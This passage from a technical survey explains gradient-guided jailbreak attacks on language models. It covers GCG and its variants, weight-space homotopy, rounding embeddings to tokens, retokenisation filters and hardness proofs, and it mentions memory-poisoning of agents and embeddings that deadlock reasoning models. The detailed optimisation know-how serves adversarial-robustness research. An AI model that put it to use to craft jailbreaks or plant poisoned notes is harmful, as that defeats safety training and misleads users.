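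The search can also work with a shortlist that is in the wrong order. It tests hundreds of candidates and keeps the best, so a shortlist is useful if it contains more good tokens than a random sample would. If one replacement in a thousand brings a large improvement, a batch of 512 random candidates has a 40% chance of including at least one. If good tokens are three times as common on the shortlist, the chance rises to 79%, even though 99.7% of the shortlist would still be of little use. The difference would hardly be noticeable in a ranking of 32,000 tokens.

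This also fits the coefficient of 0.044 in *Faster-GCG*, which concerned only the order within the shortlist. Good tokens may be more common in the shortlist than elsewhere even if their gradient scores don't distinguish them from the others in it. How much more common they are, if at all, presumably depends on the model, which could explain why guided search beats random search in only some experiments.

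The exact test also limits the damage from bad suggestions. A token like the one at 3 in the earlier example uses one forward pass, and then the search discards it. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the extra computation in terms of the number of candidates. If the gradient reflected the true effects, the attacker could take the top-ranked token, but its inaccuracy makes the 512 evaluations at each step necessary.

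An attacker can also draw some of the proposals from a source other than the gradient. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) searched for harmless inputs that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the language model Gemma 2 2B. On average, half of its search steps used the gradient, and the others used tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that position. The method did better than GCG, but it also differed in other ways, including a separate search for good starting points.

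### Changing the gradient on purpose

If attackers only need the gradient to suggest good replacements, a deliberately altered gradient might serve them better than the true one. Li and colleagues tested this with an idea from attacks on image classifiers. An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier can compute gradients on a substitute model and hope that they carry over, and researchers had found ways to modify those gradients so that they carry over better. Li and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in text, between the gradient for a small change and the effect of replacing a whole token.

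Each block of a language model computes something from its input and adds the result to that input. The gradient through a block therefore has two parts, one that passes through the addition and one that goes through the computation. Li and colleagues found that in most blocks of Llama-2, the two parts pointed in partly opposite directions. They halved the part that went through the computation and left the rest of GCG unchanged. On 100 harmful requests, the share of strings that made the model produce the exact target text rose from 54% to 72%, and the attack success rate rose from 38% to 62%. When they reduced the other part instead, both figures fell to zero.

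The altered gradient produced better shortlists even though it is no longer the derivative of the loss. The collapse in the reverse experiment shows that the choice of candidates matters a lot on this model. If the original shortlist had been no better than random, a bad gradient could hardly have done so much harm.

Other methods keep the true gradient but rely less on its value at a single point. Ben-Tov and Sharif's toolkit includes ARCA, which averages gradients over 32 samples before it proposes candidates, and MAC, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps.

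In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replaced the backward pass with a linear regression that predicts the gradient from the model's internal state partway through a forward pass. For GCG, they fitted the regression to 16,640 strings, most of which were small variations on strings from earlier attacks. The attack then used the predicted gradient to choose candidates and exact losses to select among them. They also tried predicted gradients in PGD on the embeddings, where the attacker follows the gradient directly and doesn't have to return to real tokens. The table shows success rates on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

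| Attack | Model | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| GCG | Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| GCG | Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| PGD, ten steps | Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| PGD, ten steps | Llama-2-7B | 49.3% | 15.4% |
| PGD, ten steps | Qwen3-4B | 35.6% | 3.9% |

In GCG, the predicted gradients worked as well as the exact ones, within the margin of error, and the attack ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast. In PGD, they worked much worse than the exact ones. The predictions were rough. In a related test on embeddings, they had a cosine similarity of 0.33 to 0.43 with the true gradient, and 59% to 65% of the signs agreed. PGD accumulates such errors from step to step, whereas GCG checks its candidates against the real loss at each step.

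The GCG results could mean that the predictions capture the useful part of the gradient, or that the gradient matters so little in these attacks that almost any proposals would work. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because its random baseline attached one random string to each request without searching. Ciosek and colleagues point out that this is not the same as GCG with random proposals.

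### Using gradients on the weights instead

Wang and colleagues responded to the weakness of token gradients by applying gradient descent to the model's weights instead. Weights are continuous, so gradient descent works well on them, and an attacker with a copy of the model can change them. In their method, functional homotopy, the attacker first trains the copy to be less safe and saves many intermediate versions. The attacker then finds a string that works on one of the weakened versions, where this is easy, and uses it as the starting point for attacking a version closer to the original. This repeats until the attacker reaches the unmodified model. Neighbouring versions differ only slightly, so a string that works on one is usually close to a string that works on the next.

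The attack on each version used the same greedy random search as before, without token gradients. On Llama-2, it succeeded on 99.5% of the requests after 1,000 steps, compared with 37.5% for random search directly on the original model. On Llama-3, the rate rose from 47.0% to 76.5%. The extra training took about 20 minutes for all the requests combined, while 1,000 steps of attack on a single request took about an hour.

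The paper also proves that finding the best input for an arbitrary network is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works on every network. The proof uses small artificial networks that encode logic puzzles, so it doesn't show that any particular language model is hard to attack. On Llama-2, the main obstacle was evidently finding a working string. For at least 124 of the 200 requests, one existed, but 1,000 steps of random search on the original model had failed to find it.

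## Greedy coordinate gradient, step by step

Since 2023, most gradient-guided attacks on language models have been variants of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Its main parts are older, and researchers first combined them for other purposes.

### From universal triggers to GCG

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen answer when added to any input of a given kind. The search started from filler, such as "the" repeated. At each step it averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs and used HotFlip's linear estimate to shortlist replacements for every position. Then, working from left to right, it ran the model on the shortlisted tokens for each position and kept the few sequences with the lowest loss. Three added words cut a classifier's accuracy on positive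 film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent, but it converged more slowly.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search to find out what language models had learned. It turned a task such as judging a film review into filling in a blank, and searched for extra tokens that made the right word likely. With these tokens, the model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a prompt written by hand. Each step of the search shortlists the $k$ tokens with the best estimates at one position, runs the model on each, and keeps the best.

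Neither paper dealt with chat models trained to refuse requests. Carlini and colleagues tried existing automatic attacks on such models in 2023 but could not get the attacks to work reliably. Zou and colleagues then got much better results with what they call a simple extension of AutoPrompt.

### One step of the search

GCG starts from any string of $L$ tokens, for instance a row of exclamation marks, and repeats the following step $T$ times:

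```
G = gradient of loss(x), one entry for each position and token
for each position i:
    shortlist[i] = the k tokens with the lowest entries in G[i]
for b = 1 to B:
    y[b] = copy of x
    i = random position
    y[b][i] = random token from shortlist[i]
    compute loss(y[b]) with a forward pass
x = the y[b] with the lowest loss
```

Zou and colleagues used 20 tokens, a shortlist of 256 tokens per position, a batch of 512 candidates and 500 steps. One backward pass narrows about 640,000 possible swaps to 20 × 256 = 5,120. The batch is a random sample of these, about 26 per position. It covers less than 0.1% of the possible swaps and about a tenth of the shortlisted ones, so the search usually misses even the best shortlisted swap.

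Testing the candidates takes nearly all the computation because each one needs its own forward pass (*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, 2024). A full run of 500 steps requires 256,000 of these passes.

The last line of the pseudocode picks the best candidate in the batch without comparing it with the current string. If every candidate is worse, the search still moves to the least bad one, so the loss can go up even though GCG chooses greedily among candidates.

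### Why inaccurate estimates are good enough

The attack uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps and chooses between them by their exact losses, so even a shortlist of mostly harmful swaps can be useful. Suppose the effects of the shortlisted swaps follow a bell curve, raising the loss by 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best of 512 random draws would lie about three standard deviations below the average, lowering the loss by about 0.1. If a slightly better gradient brought the average down to 0.4, the best draw would lower the loss by about 0.2, and the search would progress twice as fast even though nearly all the swaps it tried would still raise the loss.

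This fits the finding of Ciosek and colleagues that GCG works about as well with rough predicted gradients as with exact ones. The search still improves the attack. In their tests, a random string chosen without search succeeded on only 5.9% of requests to Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% of requests to Llama-2, about one eighth and one half of GCG's rates, respectively.

### The 2023 comparison

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three earlier methods on two open chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the hardest test, the attacker had to make the model output a given harmful string exactly. The test used 100 strings from a collection whose strings averaged 16 tokens. Two of the earlier methods, PEZ and GBDA (by Guo and colleagues), optimise a continuous version of the attacker's string and then convert it to tokens. Both had 16 parallel attempts per target string.

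| Method | Exact matches, Vicuna | Loss, Vicuna | Exact matches, Llama-2 | Loss, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 57% | 0.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 3% | 0.9 |
| PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 |
| GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 |

Both models are old, so these figures are weak evidence of how hard current models are to attack. But they show how much the choice of search method can matter when the model, loss and string length stay the same.

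GCG's lead over AutoPrompt was much smaller when any answer that complied with a harmful request counted as a success. With a separate string for each request, GCG succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna and AutoPrompt on 95%. On Llama-2 the figures were 56% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 requests. But when one string had to work for 25 requests at once, GCG led AutoPrompt on Llama-2 by 88% to 36%.

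Zou and colleagues attribute GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt to a single change. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads its candidates over all positions. At a given step, many positions may have no replacement that lowers the loss. Suppose that only 3 of the 20 positions have one, and that 1 in 20 shortlisted tokens at those positions lowers the loss. AutoPrompt picks a useful position in 15% of its steps and cannot lower the loss in the rest. GCG places about 77 of its 512 candidates at the three useful positions, which gives it a 98% chance that at least one lowers the loss.

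The settings may have exaggerated GCG's lead over AutoPrompt. Zou and colleagues gave both methods a batch of 512 and a shortlist of 256 tokens per position. If AutoPrompt drew its whole batch from the shortlist for one position, at least half of its forward passes tested a string already in the batch. A comparison with a longer shortlist for AutoPrompt would show how much of GCG's lead comes from searching across all positions.

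### Swaps that only help together

GCG changes one token at a time, so it can miss improvements that require changing two tokens together. In this toy example, the attacker's string has two tokens, each of which can be *blue*, *green* or *red*. The table gives the loss for the target "Roses are red".

| | Second token *blue* | Second token *green* | Second token *red* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token *blue* | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
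| First token *green* | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| First token *red* | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The best string is *red red*, with a loss of 0.3. If a search starts at *blue blue*, with a loss of 2.0, all four neighbours have a higher loss, so the starting string is a local minimum under single swaps.

If GCG tests all four neighbours, it moves to the least bad, *green blue*, at 2.4. The best neighbour of *green blue* is the previous string, *blue blue*, so the search alternates between the two forever. In a real attack, the batch is a small random sample that often leaves out the swap that would undo the last one. The search drifts more than in the toy example, but nothing directs it towards the pair of changes it needs.

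The gradient doesn't help here either, because a linear estimate adds up the effects of separate changes. Changing only the first token to *red* raises the loss by 1.0, and changing only the second raises it by 1.1. Even if the estimate were exactly right about each swap, it would predict a rise of 2.1 for the pair, but changing both lowers the loss by 1.7. Such interactions are likely in text, because a word split into two tokens may have its effect only when both pieces are present.

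How often this stops real attacks is hard to measure because nobody knows the lowest possible loss for a full-length string. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that greedy selection often traps the search in local minima, but they infer this from the algorithm's design. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence. In their functional homotopy experiments, they found working strings for many requests on which a greedy search had failed, so those searches must have stalled or run out of time.

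### Changing several tokens at once

One remedy is to let a step change more than one token. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) combines the best single swaps from the batch. When the effects of the swaps roughly add up, one step does what would otherwise take several. But the method still gets stuck in the toy example, because the solution combines the two worst swaps from *blue blue*. The two best swaps both introduce *green*, and together they give *green green*, at 2.8.

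In *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) describe MAGIC, an attack that changes several tokens in each candidate before testing it. The positions are chosen at random, and their number is the square root of the number of eligible positions. With nine eligible positions, every candidate differs from the current string in three places. Such a candidate can go directly from *blue blue* to *red red* if *red* is on both shortlists.

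In a full-sized search, this takes a lot of luck. With nine eligible positions and 256 shortlisted tokens for each, the chance that a candidate contains two particular swaps is about one in 786,000. Even if the search kept the same token sequence for all 256,000 evaluations of a standard run, it would have only a 28% chance of trying that pair, and the third new token might spoil the result. MAGIC is more likely to succeed when many different pairs would help.

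MAGIC also swaps only tokens whose own entry in the gradient is positive. GCG ignores this entry, but positions where it is high offer larger predicted improvements. Li and colleagues chose this rule after following GCG for 1,000 steps and finding that the winning swaps usually replaced tokens with positive entries.

On Llama-2, MAGIC succeeded on 74% of requests and GCG on 54%, and MAGIC was up to 1.5 times as fast. All the percentages are consistent with a test on 50 requests, in which case MAGIC would have succeeded on ten more than GCG. The method that combines the best single swaps reached 72%, so these results give no reason to prefer combining swaps at random. On the other three models, GCG already succeeded at least 92% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

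### Remembering earlier steps

GCG keeps no record of the strings it has tested, so some repetition is unavoidable. If it draws 512 swaps independently from a shortlist of 5,120, about 25 of them, or 5%, repeat an earlier one in the same batch. In *Faster-GCG*, Li and colleagues found that about 6% of the strings GCG evaluates are repeats, and they added a list of tested strings to keep the search from testing them again.

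A list of this kind can also stop the search from going back and forth. In the toy example, if the list includes the starting string, the search cannot return to *blue blue* after moving to *green blue*. The only neighbours it has not yet tested are *green green* and *green red*. It moves to *green green* at 2.8, then to *red green* at 2.7, and then to *red red*. The list quickly forces the search to try new strings here because only nine are possible. When a string has 640,000 neighbours, the list only prevents the search from returning to exactly the same string, so the search can still move around among similar ones.

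Faster-GCG needed 32,000 evaluations per request instead of 256,000. If only 6% of evaluations are repeats, avoiding them can explain only a small part of this reduction. The rest presumably comes from the distance penalty on the gradient's scores and from a new sampling rule. GCG draws all shortlisted tokens with equal probability, while Faster-GCG is more likely to draw those with better scores. Faster-GCG succeeded on an average of 78.1% of requests across five models, including 88.7% on Qwen3.5-4B, released in 2026.

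Momentum is a different kind of memory. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, build the shortlist from a running average of gradients:

$$\bar g_t = \mu\, \bar g_{t-1} + (1 - \mu)\, g_t.$$

With $\mu$ = 0.6, the current gradient has a weight of 40%, the previous one 24% and the one before that 14%. Averaging reduces noise, but the older gradients were computed for strings that the search has already left.

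For attacks on a single request, momentum made hardly any difference. After 20 steps on Vicuna, the success rate was 75.0% without momentum, 76.0% with $\mu$ = 0.6, and 72.4% with $\mu$ = 0.8. Momentum seemed more useful when one string had to work for 20 requests, where the average success rate rose from 38.1% to 48.6%. But the results varied so much across the five runs that this difference could be due to chance.

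There is also reason to expect momentum to help more in that setting. Zhang and Wei's search uses the gradient for only one request at a time, and momentum's running average brings in gradients from the others. Zou and colleagues' version for several requests gets a similar effect by summing the gradients for all of them at every step, so momentum may partly make up for a weaker baseline.

### Accepting worse strings and starting again

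A search can also leave a local minimum by deliberately accepting a worse string now and then. Tan and colleagues borrowed this idea from simulated annealing, a general method for optimisation problems with many local minima. Their variant of GCG picks a candidate at random, with a probability proportional to

$$e^{-\Delta / \tau},$$

where $\Delta$ is how far the candidate's loss lies above the best in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ determines how tolerant the search is.

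Tan and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.005 times the loss, which gives a temperature of about 0.01 in the toy example. The second-best neighbour of *blue blue* is 0.2 worse than the best, so the search is about 500 million times less likely to choose it. At this setting the rule only affects near ties, and it does little to help the search cross any but the lowest barriers. Consistent with this, the share of Llama-3.2-1B's answers without a standard refusal phrase rose from 68.7% to 73.6%, but the share that GPT-4o judged harmful stayed the same within the margin of error. Doubling the temperature made both figures worse.

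An attacker can start several searches and drop the bad ones instead of trying to rescue one that is stuck. Suppose a 500-step run has a 40% chance of success and a 50-step run has a 10% chance. Ten independent 50-step runs use the same number of steps, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If each short run has only a 3% chance, the combined chance falls to 26%, and the long run is better. Short runs work better when luck in the early steps largely decides the outcome.

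Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, tested a version of this on Llama-2, searching for one string that would work for many requests. They replaced a single 500-step run with ten 30-step runs, then continued the four most promising for 50 more steps each. The total was still 500 steps, but the success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%.

Much of this gain came from the new selection rule. GCG scores a string by its average loss over all the training requests, which can hide poor performance on a few of them. Xiao and colleagues also considered how many requests had a low loss and the average loss on the hardest ones. When they used this rule only to decide which runs to continue, and chose the final string by average loss, the success rate was 55.0%. Using it for the final choice as well added the other 24 points. The two changes work together because short runs produce more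 finished strings to choose from, but short runs with the old selection rule would probably have achieved much less.

A search can also work on many strings at once. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) uses a form of GCG for a harmless purpose, making texts harder to translate. It maintains 50 versions of a text and carries over some that are not among the best, which stops all 50 from becoming alike.

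### Moving the string within the prompt

The original attack puts the attacker's tokens after the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) also ran GCG with the tokens before the request. Neither position was better on all models.

| Model | Tokens before the request | Tokens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-v0.3 7B | 71% | 94% |
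| Llama-2 7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-v1.5 7B | 83% | 91% |

Eddoubi and colleagues then tried each finished string in the other position too, counting a success if either position worked. For strings that GCG had optimised as prefixes, this raised the success rate from 83% to 99% on Vicuna and from 71% to 80% on Mistral. A second attempt cannot lower the success rate, but this one required only one more response from the model and no further search.

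*SlotGCG* (2026) went further and inserted the tokens at every possible point in 50 prompts, running 100 steps for each. The best point varied from prompt to prompt and was never the end. This shows that an attacker gains by trying many points, but it doesn't show that the end, the usual choice, is especially bad, because the end was compared with all the other points together. If each prompt had 20 equally good points, including the end, the end would be best in only about 2 or 3 of the 50 prompts, and there would be an 8% chance that it was never best.

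### Variants against a well-tuned original

Many papers on GCG variants compare them with the original at its 2023 settings or on a reduced budget, which can make a new mechanism look better than it is. *Claudini* reports results for several variants with and without tuning by the program Optuna. Tuning alone lowered plain GCG's average loss over five tests from 4.43 to 3.26, which was better than several published variants achieved untuned. Three of those variants, Mask-GCG, SM-GCG and GCG++, did worse than even untuned GCG, with average losses between 5.6 and 6.9.

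## Why rounding back to the vocabulary breaks an attack

Gradient descent on embeddings produces vectors that almost never match real tokens. To submit text, the attacker has to replace each vector with a token, usually the one with the nearest embedding. This rounding tends to ruin the attack. In the 2023 comparison by Zou and colleagues, the two methods that converted a continuous solution into tokens produced no exact matches.

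### A near token with a high loss

A string of vectors can be projected onto the allowed token strings with little computation, just as pixel values can be clipped to their allowed range. A vocabulary is finite, so every vector has a nearest token (or several, in a rare tie), and a computer can find it by comparing distances. Each position can be rounded separately, so a string of 20 vectors and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens take 640,000 comparisons, which is little work next to running the model.

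What the attacker lacks is any assurance that the nearest token has a similar loss. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the loss is

$$L(x, y) = 25(x - y)^2 + (x + y - 1)^2.$$

Gradient descent finds the minimum at (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0. The vocabulary has two tokens.

| Token | Distance from the minimum | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.41 | 6.34 |
| (1.3, 1.3) | 1.13 | 2.56 |

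Rounding picks the first token because it is much nearer, but its loss is two and a half times as high.

The loss forms a narrow valley along the line $x = y$. It equals $2t^2 + 50s^2$ at a point that is $t$ along the valley from the minimum and $s$ to the side. If the attack works whenever the loss is below 3, the attacker can move 1.22 from the minimum along the valley but only 0.24 across it. The near token is 0.35 to the side, which is too far, while the distant token lies on the valley floor.

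The same reasoning applies to any smooth loss. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so rounding to a token at distance $r$ changes the loss only by the curvature term from before, $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa r^2$. If the attack still works after a rise of up to $m$, rounding is harmless as long as

$$r < \sqrt{2m/\kappa}.$$

Rounding an image keeps $r$ small. For text, $r$ depends on where the vocabulary's tokens are, and $\kappa$ depends on the direction in which they lie.

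An attacker could choose the token with the lowest loss instead of the nearest one, but that takes a forward pass for every candidate. The best token at one position also depends on the tokens at the others, so the attacker is back to searching over strings.

### A solution that no token could replace

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*. They wanted to keep reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, from ever finishing. They optimised a single embedding, placed before a maths problem, to make words like "Wait" and "But" more likely after each step. On 50 school-level problems, the 8-billion-parameter model R1-Llama reached the 4,000-token limit every time with the embedding, compared with 2% of the time without it.

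Researchers who replaced an optimised embedding with the nearest token found that the loss typically returned to its value before optimisation. They concluded that the distance to the nearest token was often larger than the error the attack could tolerate.

The attack tolerated some error. Zhang and colleagues optimised two embeddings independently and measured the loss at points on the straight line between them. The loss stayed low around both ends, but after rounding it was high along the whole line, including at the ends.

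They then tried to make the embedding more tolerant by adding random noise to it at every training step. The optimisation still converged when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 per coordinate, ten times that of the model's embedding table, but rounding ruined the result again. R1-Llama's embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, so the noise had a length of about 12.8, compared with about 1.3 for a typical token embedding. If only the size of the error mattered, an embedding that withstood this noise should also have withstood a move of the same length to a real token.

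Two explanations are plausible, and both may be true. First, the rounding error may lie mostly along directions in which the loss rises steeply, whereas random noise spreads over all 4,096 directions and puts little of its length into any steep one. Second, the solution may have ended up very far from every token. With the optimiser and settings that Zhang and colleagues used, a coordinate can move by roughly 0.001 per step, or about 1 over the 1,000 steps of training, which is fifty times the typical size of a coordinate in the embedding table.

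Rounding during the optimisation did not help either. Every 300 steps, Zhang and colleagues moved the embedding to the nearest token and continued from there. The loss jumped each time, and the jumps did not get smaller. They also tried other distance measures, reduced the number of dimensions before rounding, and used ten embeddings instead of one, all without success. In the end they changed the model, overwriting one token's entry in the embedding table with the optimised vector so that it no longer needed rounding. An attacker can do this only if they can modify the model before others use it.

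These failures do not prove that rounding missed a good token, because there may not have been one. R1-Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so a one-token string can put the model into at most 128,256 states, while an arbitrary vector can put it into far more. Trying every token on one problem would show whether any came close, and would take about half as many forward passes as a standard GCG run.

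Theoretical results also suggest that text can do less than free vectors. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that for certain sets of questions, text prompts of limited length cannot steer any transformer with fixed weights to every possible set of answers. Earlier work they cite shows that optimised vectors can make a suitable transformer reproduce any finite set of answers. Some continuous solutions may therefore have no equivalent in text, however carefully the attacker rounds them.

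### Cells around the tokens

Each token has a region around it, called its Voronoi cell, that contains all the points nearer to it than to any other token. Rounding can fail in different ways because it sends every point in a cell to the same token. In the earlier example with *blue* at (1, 1) and *red* at (3, 1), the cells meet where the first coordinate is 2. Rounding turns both (1.1, 1) and (1.9, 1) into *blue*, even though they are quite different inputs to the model. It also turns (2.1, 1) into *red*, although that point is nearly the same input as (1.9, 1).

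However much an attacker lowers the loss by moving embeddings within their cells, rounding undoes the entire reduction. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) adjusted the embeddings of the harmful request itself, without adding tokens, and penalized movement away from the original values. With the altered embeddings, four open models gave harmful answers to between 72% and 79% of 520 requests. But when Li and colleagues rounded the embeddings to the nearest tokens, they got back exactly the original text for every request on all four models, because no embedding had moved far enough to leave its cell.

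Li and colleagues present the unchanged text as an advantage, because the attack leaves no visible trace in the prompt. But the attack works only for someone who can feed embeddings directly into the model, since typing the rounded prompt just submits the original request.

If a change to a token's embedding is shorter than half the distance to the nearest other token's embedding, it always rounds back to the original token. The small perturbations that Xhonneux and colleagues used in training would therefore usually round back too.

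The deadlock embedding probably failed in the opposite way, by being too far from its nearest token. Cells at the edge of the vocabulary have no outer border, so the point (30, 1) still rounds to *red*, although it is 27 away and the model may respond to the two quite differently. Without a penalty on distance, the optimiser can end up at such a point.

A useful solution has to leave the region nearest the original token and stop close to another token that also has a low loss. Ordinary gradient descent on embeddings doesn't enforce any of these conditions, so some methods pull the solution towards real tokens during the search.

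### From tokens to text and back

Even a string of real tokens can fail when the attacker sends it as text. Most chat services accept only text, which a program called the tokeniser splits into tokens. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) explain in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* that every token sequence spells exactly one text, but many sequences can spell the same text. The tokeniser always splits a given text into the same sequence, known as the canonical tokenisation, which may differ from the one the attacker chose.

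*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) illustrates this with a vocabulary that contains the letters of the alphabet and the longer tokens *re*, *ol*, *ution* and *revolution*. Nine different sequences spell "revolution", including *re* + *v* + *ol* + *ution*. The tokeniser turns the word into the single token *revolution*. If an attacker's search settles on the four-token version, the model will receive one token instead of four, and the loss the attacker measured will no longer apply.

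Splitting one token of a sentence in two often has little effect on the loss. Wolf and colleagues tested 526 possible splits across twenty sentences on the model OLMo-2 7B, measuring the loss on a target text. The median split raised the loss by 0.11, which lowers the target's probability by about a tenth, and nearly two fifths of the splits reduced the loss. But the worst split raised it by 4.02, making the target about 56 times less likely.

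An attacker will probably get somewhat worse results than these. The search chose its tokens for their unusually low loss, so an unplanned change is more likely to harm the attack than a random split is to harm an ordinary sentence. Re-tokenisation can also change several tokens at once, and in Wolf and colleagues' tests the loss rose on average as they made more splits.

The usual remedy is a filter. The attack program converts each candidate string $x$ to text, tokenises the text again, and keeps the candidate only if

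$$\text{encode}(\text{decode}(x)) = x.$$

The filter in nanoGCG, a widely used GCG implementation, discards many candidates. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing language models, reports that the filter discarded 54.7% of 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs. At that rate, a batch of 512 candidates shrinks to about 232 unless the program draws replacements.

That filter also misses some bad candidates because it checks the attacker's string in isolation. Suppose the fixed text before the string ends in "revol" and the string begins with the token *ution*. The string passes the filter on its own, but in the full prompt the tokeniser merges "revolution" into one token. *AdversariaLLM* therefore tokenises the whole conversation, including the markers between turns, and rejects 56.4% of candidates. The average difference is small, but it affected 94% of the runs, and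 in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older filters were impossible to produce by typing.

Such details can make a model look more robust than it is. Together with other corrections, such as the handling of spaces and end-of-turn markers, the stricter filter raised GCG's measured success rate by up to 28% on some models, even though the weights, requests and algorithm stayed the same.

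Images rarely have this problem. Once the colour values are whole numbers, a lossless file format preserves them exactly.

### Is the problem hard because it is NP-hard?

In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) traces the difficulty of rounding to computational complexity. The paper studies AI agents that store notes and look them up by similarity. An attacker wants to plant a note whose embedding is similar enough to a user's question for the agent to retrieve it, but not so similar that a detector flags it. Gowda argues that finding such a note with a limited number of token edits is NP-hard because the attacker has to return to whole tokens.

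The argument relies on the closest vector problem, in which the task is to find whole-number multiples of given vectors whose sum is as close as possible to a target point. This problem is NP-hard, though it would be ordinary linear algebra if fractional multiples were allowed.

The valley-shaped loss from earlier is a small example of this problem. $L(x, y)$ is the squared distance between the target (0, 1) and the sum of $x$ times (5, 1) and $y$ times (−5, 1), so it is zero at $x = y = 0.5$. Suppose $x$ and $y$ represent two positions in a string, each of which must be 0 or 1. All four possible strings are equally far from (0.5, 0.5), but 00 and 11 have a loss of 1, while 01 and 10 have a loss of 25. The loss is lower when the two positions match, but rounding each one separately doesn't take this into account.

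Gowda's construction uses a toy encoder that adds up one vector for each token in the text. Choosing the tokens then means choosing a coefficient of 0 or 1 for each vector. The closest vector problem allows any integer coefficient, so the proof as written has a gap, although finding a subset of vectors that adds up to a target is also a hard problem.

Yu and colleagues show more directly that it is NP-complete to decide whether a text prompt of limited length can bring a transformer's loss on a task down to a given level. This holds even if the task is a single question with a single desired answer, which resembles attacking a chatbot with one request and one target string. Their proof, like the NP-hardness proof by Wang and colleagues, encodes a logic puzzle in a specially built network.

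The corresponding problem for images is also NP-complete, so these results don't explain the gap between text and images. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that checking simple properties of ReLU networks with real-number inputs is NP-complete. ReLU units pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) includes adversarial robustness among these properties.

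The difficulty for continuous inputs comes from the network's units, each of which is either on or off. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse. Gowda's statement that the continuous problem is solvable in polynomial time applies only within one such fixed pattern. A network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ patterns. Katz and colleagues worked with networks of 300 units, which can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, roughly the number of 20-token strings from a vocabulary of 32,000.

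Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved several properties of these networks, which were prototypes for a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and they note that performance in practice "can be quite reasonable". Attacking an image classifier is easier still, because the attacker needs to find only one input in the box that works, whereas a proof of robustness must rule out every one. Projected gradient descent usually finds such an input on an ordinary classifier within a few steps.

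Discrete problems can be easy in practice. In Gowda's experiments, an attacker who greedily replaced words with synonyms got 80% to 100% of the planted notes past the detector, with about four or five replacements per note and no loss in retrieval. The encoder gave synonyms nearly the same embedding, so each replacement moved the embedding only slightly and kept the text valid.

Worst-case complexity therefore cannot explain the practical difference between images and text. Whether following the gradient and rounding at the end works depends on how far apart a particular model's token embeddings are and how sharply its loss changes between them.

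## Optimising over mixtures of tokens

An optimiser that can move an embedding freely may leave it far from every token's embedding. Several attacks therefore optimise a set of weights on the tokens, so that the model's input is always a mixture of real token embeddings. The first such attacks failed almost completely against chat models in 2023, but some later ones have matched or beaten greedy coordinate gradient.

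### A set with tokens at its corners

In this relaxation, each position of the attacker's string holds a vector $\pi$ with one weight for every token in the vocabulary. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1:

$$\Delta = \Big\{\pi : \pi_j \ge 0,\ \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_j = 1\Big\}.$$

The model's input is the weighted average of the token embeddings, $e(\pi)$. The set $\Delta$ of possible weights $\pi$ is the probability simplex. With three tokens, it is a triangle with a token at each corner and mixtures everywhere else. A mixture can't move as far from the token embeddings as a free embedding can. In the earlier example, *red* at (3, 1) has the largest first coordinate of the four tokens, so no mixture of them can reach (30, 1).

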